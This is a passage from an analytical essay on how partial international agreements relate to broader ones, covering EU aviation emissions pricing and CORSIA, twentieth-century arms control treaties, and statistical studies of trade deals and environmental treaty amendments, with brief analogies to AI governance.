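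The wording also cannot bind anyone as a treaty can. Reuters' *European emissions proposal faces Middle East pushback at UN aviation agency* notes that ICAO cannot impose rules on its 193 members. It also reports that Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, urged governments at an ICAO meeting in Montreal in November 2026 to avoid duplicate or extraterritorial schemes. Saudi Arabia wants CORSIA to be the only emissions scheme for international flights, and would have less need to argue for this if everyone agreed that the 2019 resolution had settled the question. Qatar proposed that ICAO study how the European plan would affect CORSIA. Several European countries disagreed with both the Saudi position and Qatar's proposal.

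In its *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026), ICAO also objected to initiatives other than the European plan, often meant to raise money for climate and development, saying that they did not fit the Assembly's decisions. It has thus used an agreement about offsetting to argue against charges with different purposes.

IATA relies on the same idea. It says that governments chose CORSIA because a global solution was better than overlapping regional ones, and it calls the new proposal a repeat of the mistake of 2012. It also objects that Europe has no right to charge for emissions outside its territory, an objection it would presumably raise even if CORSIA did not exist.

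### Did CORSIA displace the wider price?

The dates count against the simple claim that CORSIA made Europe give up its carbon price on international flights. Europe backed down in November 2012, almost four years before CORSIA was agreed in October 2016. It did so under pressure from China and the United States, which included threats over aircraft orders and trade. The Commission later proposed pricing only the emissions within European airspace, but that proposal also failed, three years before CORSIA.

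The 2026 proposal supports the same conclusion. When the Commission found CORSIA inadequate, it lost its best official reason for exempting any route. Yet it proposed to exempt flights to the United States and China while pricing those to Turkey, North Africa and the Gulf. Transfers through foreign hubs partly explain this choice, but Brazzola also observes that the proposal leaves out the routes where pricing would do the most diplomatic damage. Even so, the US transport department told Reuters in July that it was "deeply concerned". If foreign power can protect a route after the Commission has found CORSIA inadequate, it could probably have protected that route without CORSIA.

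However, the exemption was temporary, and the EU had to justify each renewal. In 2012 and 2014 the justification was that ICAO might produce a scheme, and from 2017 it was that ICAO had produced one. The prospect of an agreement was used to justify the exemption before the agreement existed, so the four-year gap is weaker evidence against CORSIA's influence than it first appears. A government that simply feared Chinese retaliation would have found that awkward to say in public, but with CORSIA it could say that it was supporting multilateral cooperation.

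The six governments give both reasons in their note. They warn that past measures affecting foreign flights provoked strong reactions, with consequences beyond aviation. They also argue that a European substitute could weaken other countries' commitment to CORSIA just as its compulsory phase begins. The text doesn't show which reason moved them. The second may be a real concern. If India or China stayed out because Europe had stopped relying on CORSIA, the world might lose more offsetting than Europe gained in priced emissions.

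The behaviour of the airlines is better evidence of forestalling. Brazzola reports that the industry regarded CORSIA as inadequate until recently. As the European review approached, IATA and the trade body Airlines for Europe began calling for a stronger CORSIA, which she sees as a clear attempt to keep international flights out of the ETS. EasyJet and Ryanair, which had supported wider European coverage, changed sides. Higher fuel prices after the war in Iran may partly explain that reversal, since they made any new charge more painful. But the industry began to support the weaker scheme when it faced a stronger one, which is much what Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model would predict.

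Some businesses have also begun to depend on CORSIA. The *Financial Times* reported that some developers, traders and insurers of carbon credits welcomed the 2032 review because they hope the scheme will be joined to the European system. These businesses would gain from a larger CORSIA, and some might benefit from stricter offsetting rules. They would gain much less from a European carbon price that airlines met with allowances instead of credits.

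CORSIA seems to have helped the opponents of a wider carbon price, but there is little sign that it satisfied the supporters. The *Joint letter aviation ETS scope extension* (2026), sent by campaign groups and some companies in April 2026, asked the Commission to cover all departures. The Commission says that most respondents to its consultation, from business as well as civil society, thought the current treatment of flights beyond Europe was inadequate.

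If CORSIA displaced European carbon pricing anywhere, it most likely did so on routes inside the 5,000-kilometre line. Turkey and the Gulf states have less leverage over Europe than the United States or China, and the Commission was willing to price these flights once it had judged CORSIA inadequate. If the EU would have priced them without CORSIA when the exemption ran out at the end of 2016, the delay until 2029 would amount to twelve years at about 21 million tonnes a year, or some 250 million tonnes of emissions that escaped the European price. This is an upper limit, because traffic collapsed during the pandemic and the EU might well have found another reason to wait.

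CORSIA probably did less than American and Chinese opposition to keep the European carbon price off long routes, but it may matter more in future. Brazzola thinks the present scheme is close to the most that ICAO's members can agree on, and she warns that Europe would find it very hard to abandon offsetting after building its own policy around it.

The 2023 review clause did at least reopen the question by requiring the Commission to judge CORSIA by a fixed date. Without it, the six governments could have defended the existing arrangement with no official finding against them. The decision of Parliament and the Council should reveal more than any of the earlier renewals, because in 2017 and 2023 they could say that CORSIA deserved a chance. If they now remove even the nearby routes and cite CORSIA as the reason, they will be relying on a scheme that the EU's own assessment has found too weak.

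## Arms control agreements that began with part of the problem

Four times in the twentieth century, governments restricted one part of a weapons problem and later signed a broader treaty. The gap was nineteen months for landmines, eight years for warships, almost twenty-one years for chemical weapons and thirty-three years for nuclear tests. The first agreement on nuclear tests probably delayed the broader one, even though the order of events in all four cases suggests steady progress towards broader limits.

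### Nuclear tests: 1963, 1974 and 1996

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, then called for a halt to all testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a complete ban in 1958. On 5 August 1963 they instead signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allows them underground.

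The complete ban failed mainly over inspections. Seismographs could pick up most underground explosions but could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, the United States came down from 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and John F. Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. Part of the American demand probably rested on a mistake by Air Force analysts, who had overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

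In April 1959, Dwight Eisenhower proposed banning only atmospheric nuclear tests. Khrushchev wanted a complete ban, so he refused a partial one until the late spring of 1963, but the Soviet Union still got only the partial treaty.

Testing then moved underground. The figures below are combined totals for the three signatories, calculated from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which uses data from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

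| Year | Above ground or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 |

The zeros for 1959 and 1960 reflect a voluntary moratorium, which collapsed in September 1961. The three countries averaged 36 tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and 61 a year from 1964 to 1970, so they tested more often under the treaty than in the 1950s, when their testing provoked the protests. They carried out 136 underground tests by the end of 1963 and another 1,199 after that.

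The treaty did not cause all of this shift. The United States exploded 57 devices underground in 1962, more than in any later year, but the Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before the treaty and was conducting 18 a year by 1966. Burr and Montford report that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition would have doomed the treaty in the Senate, supported it on condition that the White House met their demands on nuclear testing. The agreement to stop other tests therefore came with an American commitment to continue testing underground.

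Protest did much to bring about the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, credited "persistent pressure" from leaders and movements around the world, according to the History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*. Campaigners wanted a complete ban but had concentrated on fallout, which was leaving radioactive strontium in children's teeth. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that the treaty made disarmament harder to pursue because it removed this visible reminder of the arms race.

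Public concern about nuclear war fell between 1959 and 1964, according to Gallup figures in the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud*. The share of Americans who named it as the country's most urgent problem apparently dropped from 64 per cent to 16 per cent. But the Cuban missile crisis and the treaty both came between those polls, so the figures cannot separate the treaty's effect from relief that the crisis had passed. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* lists the treaty as one cause of the disarmament movement's decline, along with exhaustion, better relations with Moscow and the Vietnam War.

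Mass protest against nuclear weapons returned in the 1980s, but UNIDIR describes testing as at best a marginal issue in it. If exhaustion and Vietnam had been the whole explanation, opposition to testing should have come back with the movement's other concerns. However, campaigners had new missiles to oppose by then, which may explain some of the difference.

In 1974 Washington and Moscow agreed on a second partial measure, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground military tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. John Edmonds, who later led the British team in talks on a complete ban, did not think this seriously limited weapons development. The Swedish negotiator Alva Myrdal called it a "disgraceful conspiracy" that strangled attempts at a total ban. Jimmy Carter evidently shared some of this scepticism. He declined to push for ratification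 and sought a complete ban instead, but those talks failed, and the threshold treaty did not enter into force until December 1990.

A companion treaty of 1976 covered nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which hardly anyone needed, but it provided for data exchanges and for inspections at the sites of larger explosions. UNIDIR quotes Roland Timerbaev, a senior Soviet negotiator, as saying that the treaty may have laid some of the groundwork for later verification. If he was right, it did more for a complete ban than the treaty restricting weapons tests, even though it covered a less important activity.

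Johnson (2004), in *The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, attributes the breakthrough to the end of the Cold War, which renewed public pressure and gave governments a political reason to act. Russia stopped testing in 1991 and the United States in 1992. The earlier treaties helped too, but less. In the preamble to the 1963 treaty, the parties promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty referred to this promise. The 1968 treaty also had an initial term of only 25 years. As the 1995 decision on its extension approached, countries without nuclear weapons gained leverage over those that had them, which they used to press for a complete ban.

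The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, but it can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The norm against testing has so far worked better than the treaty's legal status would suggest. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, last reviewed in October 2025, records no test by any country except North Korea since 1998, and none at all since September 2017.

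No complete test ban was ready to sign in 1963, because the two sides had not agreed on inspections and the Joint Chiefs opposed a ban. The partial treaty therefore did not displace one, but it probably delayed one by weakening the public pressure that might have led to an agreement on inspections. To settle this, historians would need to know whether Khrushchev would have accepted five inspections if the protests had continued, and whether five would have satisfied the Senate. American senators received many letters about testing in 1963. Comparing how often those letters and later ones mentioned fallout or the arms race would show how much of the movement the partial treaty had satisfied.

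### Warships: 1922, 1930 and the collapse

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited battleships and battlecruisers, the most expensive weapons of the time. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of them, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty also limited aircraft carriers. Cruisers, the smaller and faster ships that patrolled trade routes, could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but the treaty did not limit how many a country could build.

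The American delegation had tried to extend the battleship ratios to other ships. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, France blocked the attempt, which suited Britain because it thought it needed seventy cruisers to police its empire.

Navies that could no longer compete in battleships competed in cruisers instead, and built them close to the size limit. The first American ships of the new type, the Pensacola class, displaced just under 10,000 tons and carried ten eight-inch guns, according to StMU Research Scholars, a student history project. Pen & Sword Books' *Warships After Washington* says the treaty also influenced the development of very large destroyers and submarines. Japan designed an aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to be too small to count as a carrier under the Washington rules.

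A 1927 attempt at Geneva to limit the five powers' cruisers failed after France and Italy declined to take part and Britain and the United States disagreed over the ships' size and number. At London in 1930, the three largest navies agreed to a maximum of 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, with tonnage limits for light cruisers. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the destroyer limits as 150,000 tons each for Britain and the United States and 105,500 for Japan. The treaty also limited submarines and closed the loophole for small carriers. France and Italy did not accept the new tonnage limits.

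Writers on the period explain the success in two ways. In Weapons and Warfare's account, a flaw in the narrow Washington treaty led to the broader agreement. The treaty had set the cruiser limit so high that Britain could not afford the number of ships it wanted, so Britain came back to ask for lower limits. Naval Gazing (2019), a specialist blog, instead credits the embarrassment of Geneva and the collapse of the world economy, which left governments short of money.

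The two explanations are compatible, since an expensive race is harder to sustain in a depression, but they differ on what would have happened without the 1922 treaty. If navies would have built large cruisers anyway, the Depression alone might have produced a limit. But if the treaty's 10,000-ton standard created the race, the London agreement partly fixed a problem that the Washington agreement had caused. Design papers from before 1922 could help distinguish these possibilities by showing how large a cruiser each navy wanted before the treaty set a standard.

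The evidence that one treaty led to the other is still stronger here than for nuclear tests. The same governments returned to the same subject, reused the categories and the method of ratios, and limited the ships that their first agreement had left unlimited. But after 1930 the rivalry moved again, this time to smaller ships. The London treaty did not count most ships of 600 tons or less, so Japan built torpedo boats below that size and loaded them with heavy weapons. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

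In December that year Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. The main limits on numbers and tonnage lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker replacement that year, which restricted the size of ships but not the size of fleets.

The broader agreement may have hastened the collapse. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of American heavy cruiser tonnage and got about 60. Officers who opposed the deal later forced many of its supporters out of senior posts. The main competing explanation is Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931, because a government set on expansion in China would have wanted a larger fleet whatever it had signed in London. Which explanation is right depends on whether the officers who favoured limits could have kept control of the navy if Japan had never had to accept cruiser ratios.

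*AI Dialogue with China*, an article from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, uses this history to argue against binding AI agreements. It says that Japan's exit left its rivals with navies designed around limits that Japan no longer recognised. That is partly right, since a fleet takes years to build. But Japan's notice gave its rivals two years to prepare, and the treaties had also kept Japan's navy much smaller than that of the United States, which had far more industry to build ships. Whether the treaties favoured Japan depends on how much Congress would have spent on the navy without them, and in the 1920s Congress was reluctant to build even the cruisers that the treaty allowed.

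### Biological weapons first, chemical weapons later

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but not their possession. When governments discussed banning possession in the late 1960s, the Soviet Union and many non-aligned countries wanted one treaty to cover both kinds of weapon. In August 1968, Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. It presented a draft convention on 10 July 1969, according to Hansard (1969), the record of the British Parliament.

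A minister later told the House of Lords that progress was more likely if negotiators treated biological and chemical weapons separately. He thought the need to deal with biological weapons was perhaps greater, and he noted that countries accepting the draft would promise to continue negotiations on chemical weapons (Hansard). Opponents of the split feared that this promise would mean little once the easier issue, biological weapons, was settled.

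American policy then made it even easier to ban biological weapons, already the easier half of the problem. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an immediate review of the chemical and biological weapons programmes in 1969. That November Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons but kept a chemical arsenal. The Soviet Union agreed to deal with the two separately in 1971, and on 5 August the two superpowers presented identical drafts of a biological weapons treaty. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, negotiators finished the text that September. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

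The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of a whole class of weapons, so it was broad within its subject, but it had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto an investigation. After signing, the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street cites this as its second warning about AI, because the countries that complied did not know they were the only ones complying.

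The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in January 1993. It has an inspectorate, requires states to declare and destroy their stocks, and lets one party request an inspection of another at short notice. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had promised in Article IX to negotiate a chemical weapons ban in good faith, which gave supporters a text to cite for two decades. That promise does not explain the timing well, though, because it was already binding in 1985, when a treaty was still far away. By the late 1980s, Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran had shown that the 1925 protocol was not enough. In 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted inspections on Soviet territory, which Moscow had resisted for decades.

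On this evidence, the biological convention came before the chemical one but probably had little effect on it. It may have delayed the chemical convention, but that is hard to support. Separating the two removed a subject that negotiators might have traded, as the theory of settling the easy issue first would predict, but Nixon had already given up American biological weapons without asking for anything in return. A combined treaty would also have faced the same Soviet refusal of inspections. Soviet records from the 1970s might show whether Moscow would have accepted inspections of chemical plants in exchange for a concession on biological weapons.

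The separation may have done more harm to the biological ban itself. Governments later spent more than six years drafting a protocol to add declarations and inspections like those in the chemical convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would do little to deter cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The biological convention still has no inspectorate.

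If negotiators had kept chemical and biological weapons together until 1993, biological laboratories might have come under the same inspection system as chemical plants. Or both treaties might have failed because biological laboratories are hard to inspect. The equipment that makes a biological weapon can also make a vaccine, and an illegal stock may be small enough to destroy before inspectors arrive. Which outcome was more likely depends on whether the chemical industry and the American government, which accepted inspections of chemical plants, would also have accepted inspections of drug companies to get a combined treaty.

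### Landmines and a second forum

The fastest of the four sequences began with a disappointing revision of the rules on mines in 1996. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 regulates weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and its second protocol restricts mines. By the mid-1990s mines were killing and maiming large numbers of civilians long after wars had ended, so the parties met to revise the protocol. They worked by consensus and could not agree in January 1996. On 3 May they adopted stricter rules that still allowed armies to use anti-personnel mines, although more than 40 states already supported a total ban.

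*Land Mines* (Wurst, 1996) describes diplomats applauding themselves while campaigners for a ban, some of whom had lost limbs to mines, sat in silence at the back of the room. Many people at the time considered the revised protocol the strictest agreement governments would accept, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), a history by two members of the Red Cross delegation to the later negotiations.

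Canada used the closing session to invite states that favoured a ban to a separate meeting. Fifty states attended as full participants in Ottawa that October. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Austrian delegate Werner Ehrlich had already drafted the beginnings of a text in April out of frustration with the official talks, according to the encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty*.

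The new process changed who could take part and how they decided. At a conference in Brussels in June 1997, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only governments that supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo, and two-thirds of them could settle any question if they failed to reach consensus. The United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for mines inside mixed weapons systems. Under the old rules it could have blocked the text until it got them. In Oslo the other delegations refused, and the conference finished ahead of its three-week schedule. In December 121 governments signed the Ottawa Treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

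Historians and officials agree that the Ottawa Treaty grew out of the failure of the first negotiation. UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* says that the parties' inability to agree on a total prohibition "resulted in" the treaty. Maslen and Herby write that Canada acted because momentum might otherwise have slackened. They also credit the Red Cross, the campaigners, the South African chairman in Oslo and the attention that followed the death of Princess Diana, who had campaigned against mines. It is therefore hard to say whether the weak protocol helped, or whether a complete breakdown of the talks in May 1996 would have been just as likely to lead to the treaty.

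The Ottawa negotiators took their definition of a transfer almost unchanged from the earlier text. They also took its definition of an anti-personnel mine but removed the word "primarily", which the Red Cross feared armies would use to give an obvious anti-personnel mine some other official purpose. Reusing the definitions saved time and let delegates correct a fault they had already argued over, but they might have been able to write their own within the same fourteen months.

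A stronger protocol might have been more of an obstacle to a second treaty. If the 1996 revision had banned all mines without a self-destruct mechanism, for example, some of the 50 governments in Ottawa might have decided that the problem was under control. The instructions they gave their delegates in the spring of 1996 would show what the official talks would have had to achieve to satisfy them.

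The protocol became an alternative for countries that did not want a ban. The Heritage Foundation's *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, published while Barack Obama was reviewing American policy, urged the United States to shun the Ottawa Treaty and pursue arms control through what it called serious diplomacy. It noted that American policy on landmines stemmed from the older convention. China, India, Pakistan and Russia also accepted the 1996 protocol and stayed outside the ban. These countries all had military reasons to keep mines and would probably have refused to sign the ban even without the protocol, which at least gave them some rules to follow.

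Supporters of a mine ban could leave the blocked forum because a ban is useful even without the largest armies. Each country that destroys its stocks and clears its land saves lives there. A cap on AI training could not start this way because it needs both the United States and China. Talks on autonomous weapons have taken place under the same 1980 convention, and supporters of limits on those weapons face a similar choice about whether to leave.

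Russia's absence has also weakened commitment to the treaty among its members. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would withdraw. The Ottawa rules let a party leave six months after giving notice unless it is at war, so the governments that felt most exposed had reason to leave before any fighting reached them.

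## Statistical studies of how agreements change

All four arms control sequences ended in a broader treaty, but the results are more mixed in large samples, which also include uneventful cases. In the main sample of environmental treaties, most never formally changed. In trade, partial deals held back general tariff cuts in the United States but encouraged them in Latin America.

### Trade: opposite results in two places

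Trade is the best subject for a statistical test because every good has a tariff, whether or not a partial deal covers it. Researchers can therefore study how a partial deal affected the general tariff, the rate a country charges World Trade Organization (WTO) members with which it has no special deal. They do this by comparing goods that face a lower tariff when imported from favoured partners with similar goods that do not.

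Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, used detailed US tariff data and found that preferential deals had held back general tariff cuts. Suppose two similar goods both face a 10 per cent tariff, and a partner country can sell the first duty-free but not the second. If world trade talks then lower the general tariff to 8 per cent on the first good and 6 per cent on the second, the two-point gap is the estimated effect of the preference. Limão's review of this research, *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, reports that the European Union's preferential deals also held back its general tariff cuts in the Uruguay Round.

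Governments do not choose goods for preferences at random, which could bias the comparison. But if they kept their most sensitive industries out of preferential deals and also protected them in the world talks, the goods with preferences would show larger general cuts, the opposite of what Limão found. A more serious weakness is that the comparison captures only the direct effect on each good. If fear of regional deals also led other governments to complete the Uruguay Round, tariffs on goods with and without preferences would have fallen further, and the gap between them would not show it.

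Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does regionalism affect trade liberalization toward non-members?*, studied ten Latin American countries from 1990 to 2001, industry by industry. When a country cut its tariff for a partner in some industry, it later cut its general tariff in that industry too. The general cut was larger when the partner was an important supplier, probably because a tariff does little for domestic producers once a big foreign competitor no longer pays it. They found no such effect in customs unions, whose members share one tariff towards outsiders. But they write in their VoxEU summary that neither customs unions nor the other agreements led countries to raise barriers against outsiders.

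Many Latin American governments were opening their economies in those years, so the same reformers may have wanted both kinds of cut. Comparing industries helps test this explanation, because general enthusiasm for free trade should have lowered tariffs everywhere, not mainly where a partner had just received a preference. The comparison is less useful if reformers started with the industries that were easiest to open.

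Several differences between the two studies could explain the opposite results:

- The US study concerns tariffs that governments negotiated with one another. The Latin American study concerns the rates that countries actually charged, which a government could lower by itself.
- Rich countries often use preferences as the "goodies bag" that Baldwin described, which makes general tariff cuts more expensive for them, according to the model in *Are Preferential Trade Agreements with Non-trade Objectives a Stumbling Block*.
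- Some preferences are only partial. *Preferential trade agreements*, a case study of US imports, found the blocking effect only for goods that received full preference.

The two studies differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters most. *The “Emulator Effect” of the Uruguay Round on US Regionalism* (2014) presents evidence that influence can also run the other way, with the world agreement shaping later American regional deals. This makes it harder to treat either kind of deal as simply the cause of the other.

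The customs union result is the most useful for AI. A partial deal encouraged further tariff cuts when members could make them alone, but not when they had to act together. That fits the earlier distinction between a treaty that sets a minimum and one with an exclusivity clause.

### Strict rules and wide membership

Many scholars assume that a treaty can have strict rules or many members but not both. If so, an agreement's rules would become harder to tighten as more countries joined.

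Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses a bargaining model to show that this conclusion depends on assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose five states have agreed to cut a harmful activity by 10 per cent, and a sixth will accept only 5. If everyone must make the same cut, admitting the sixth state halves the requirement. If each state may have its own figure, the sixth can join at 5 while the others stay at 10. The model does not measure how often real treaties allow different figures.

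Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied which countries joined more than 200 global environmental treaties. Countries did not appear to avoid treaties with monitoring and enforcement, but this may be because negotiators include strict monitoring mainly when they already know that most governments will accept it. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members, and those with procedures for settling disputes also tended to attract more. However, ratification records for 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000 show that "hard" treaties, with precise duties and strong monitoring or enforcement, did deter governments from ratifying.

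Studies like these usually judge how strict a treaty is from its text. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, distinguishes what a treaty requires from how much cooperation its members actually achieve. A treaty with an enforcement clause that nobody expects to use looks strict on paper but may produce little cooperation.

The conflict may also fade with time. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that it exists when a large group of states first negotiates a trade deal, because their preferences differ so much. They expect it to be absent from follow-up deals. That would favour starting with an easy agreement, but only if the same group would sign both deals.

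### Do treaties achieve their aims?

A first agreement that achieves nothing gives governments little reason to try a stricter one. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected 224 statistical evaluations of treaties for *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. Only about 82 reported results in enough detail to combine, and these covered 53 treaties, one of the authors told Nautilus.

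The researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its margin of uncertainty, so that they could combine outcomes as different as child labour and pollution. A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero but not how large it is. Trade and finance treaties had clear effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security did not.

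*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed likely to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is discouraging for the US-China incident channel, which has no penalties. However, the channel is meant to pass on warnings, and a government could do that even without the threat of punishment.

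Some treaties may have worked even if the average effect is zero, because the average combines the Montreal Protocol with environmental treaties that changed nothing. With so few treaties in the sample, "no measurable effect" often means that nobody has measured the effect well. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that the quality and breadth of the evidence must improve.

The positive findings also deserve suspicion because the countries that join an agreement may be the ones that would have complied anyway, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) tested how badly this distorts results. They took 94 statistical models from 16 published studies of matters such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, and added to each model whether the country belonged to the WTO or its predecessor. Membership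 served as a placebo, since it should have had little to do with these outcomes.

There were 31 apparent effects, when chance alone would have produced nine or ten. The results for the treaty on trade in endangered species were about as bad. Joining that treaty appeared to cut the probability of political instability by 43 per cent. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes created new false results.

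Selection of this kind should usually make treaties look better than they are. That makes it hard to accept, for example, Poirier and Hoffman's report that the 1947 trade agreement reduced child labour, and it makes the disappointing results harder to dismiss. In human rights, though, selection can make treaties look worse than they are, because repressive governments may sign for the diplomatic reward.

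### How often treaties change

Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, measured growth more directly. They recorded every amendment, protocol and addendum to 371 environmental treaties from 1945 to 2015, drawn mostly from the International Environmental Agreements Database. By the end of 2015, the parties had formally changed 141 of the treaties (38 per cent) at least once. Laurens has since listed obstacles to changing treaties, including political resistance, the need for consensus and a shortage of money.

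The 38 per cent figure counts a protocol that cuts pollution, an amendment that loosens a limit and a purely administrative change as the same event, so it doesn't measure how often agreements become stricter. It also leaves out decisions that parties take at their regular meetings without changing the text. For example, the members of a 1996 convention on sea turtles have never amended it but have adopted numerous resolutions. Treaties signed shortly before 2015 also had little time to change.

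Laurens and colleagues then estimated which treaties changed sooner and more often. In the table, 2.0 means a treaty with the feature changed at twice the rate of an otherwise similar one without it. "Unclear" means the estimate could easily be due to chance.

| Feature | All changes | Protocols only | Amendments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings of member governments | Unclear | 3.4 | 4.6 |
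| A written procedure for changing the treaty | 2.0 | Unclear | 5.2 |
| A formal role for experts, campaigners or the public | Unclear | Unclear | 0.4 |
| Each further kind of restriction in the original text | 1.2 | Unclear | Unclear |

The last row shows that treaties with few restrictions changed somewhat less often than others. They should have changed more often if governments generally started with an easy text and tightened it later. The pattern is no longer clear when protocols and amendments are analyzed separately, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that undemanding treaties are especially likely to grow.

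The row on experts is surprising because the Montreal Protocol's technical panels apparently did much to speed it up. But the result may mean little. The category mixes scientific committees with clauses that only encourage public participation, and the negative result for amendments did not hold when the researchers removed the most frequently changed treaties.

Failure to ratify had the strongest association with how fast treaties changed. For every additional 10 per cent of original signatories that did not ratify, a treaty changed about 39 per cent faster. Laurens and colleagues think the other governments learn something from a refusal that they did not know when they signed. A revision that wins back reluctant states need not be stricter, though. It might provide funding, as the ozone treaty did for China and India, or weaken the rules.

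New members can also change a treaty's direction. Ten countries signed the 1946 whaling convention, mainly to keep whale stocks large enough to hunt. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no interest in whaling, and its members set the commercial catch limit at zero. In this case, adding countries led to stricter limits because the newcomers wanted tighter rules than the founders did.

In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin (2023) studied a larger sample of 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half had amendment provisions. Those treaties averaged 1.42 amendments each, against 0.10 for the rest. A few often-amended treaties account for much of the gap, since among treaties amended at least once, those with provisions averaged 5.58 amendments and those without averaged 2.33. Dividing each group's overall average by the average for its amended treaties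 suggests that parties had amended about 25 per cent of the treaties with provisions and 4 per cent of those without.

Drafters who expect to revise a treaty have more reason to include such a clause, and so do large groups of states, which would find it hard to renegotiate from scratch. The association therefore doesn't show that adding the clause makes a treaty six times as likely to change. *A springboard or a safeguard?* (Laurens 2024) examines how the affinity between parties affects the adaptability they build into a treaty. If affinity does have an effect, friendly and hostile groups may have different clauses as well as different histories.

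Most of the procedures that Bélanger and Morin found also let each state refuse changes. The parties to the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, added 20 substances to the original 12. At the time of the study, Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven. A count of amendments would therefore show steady growth even though Australia's obligations had not grown.

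### The agreements that nobody signed

All these samples include only agreements that governments reached, so they leave out failed negotiations. Governments also tend to pick subjects on which they can agree.

Suppose there are 100 international problems, 60 easy and 40 hard. Governments sign a first agreement on each of 50 easy problems and 10 hard ones. Half of the agreements on easy problems later grow, and so does one of the agreements on hard problems. A researcher who counts treaties finds that 26 out of 60 grew, or 43 per cent. But only one of the 10 agreements on hard problems grew (10 per cent), and only one of the 40 hard problems got an agreement that grew (2.5 per cent).

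To correct this, a researcher would have to start from a list of problems or proposals and follow each one, including those that governments dropped. Collecting more treaties would not help, because the missing cases never produced a treaty.

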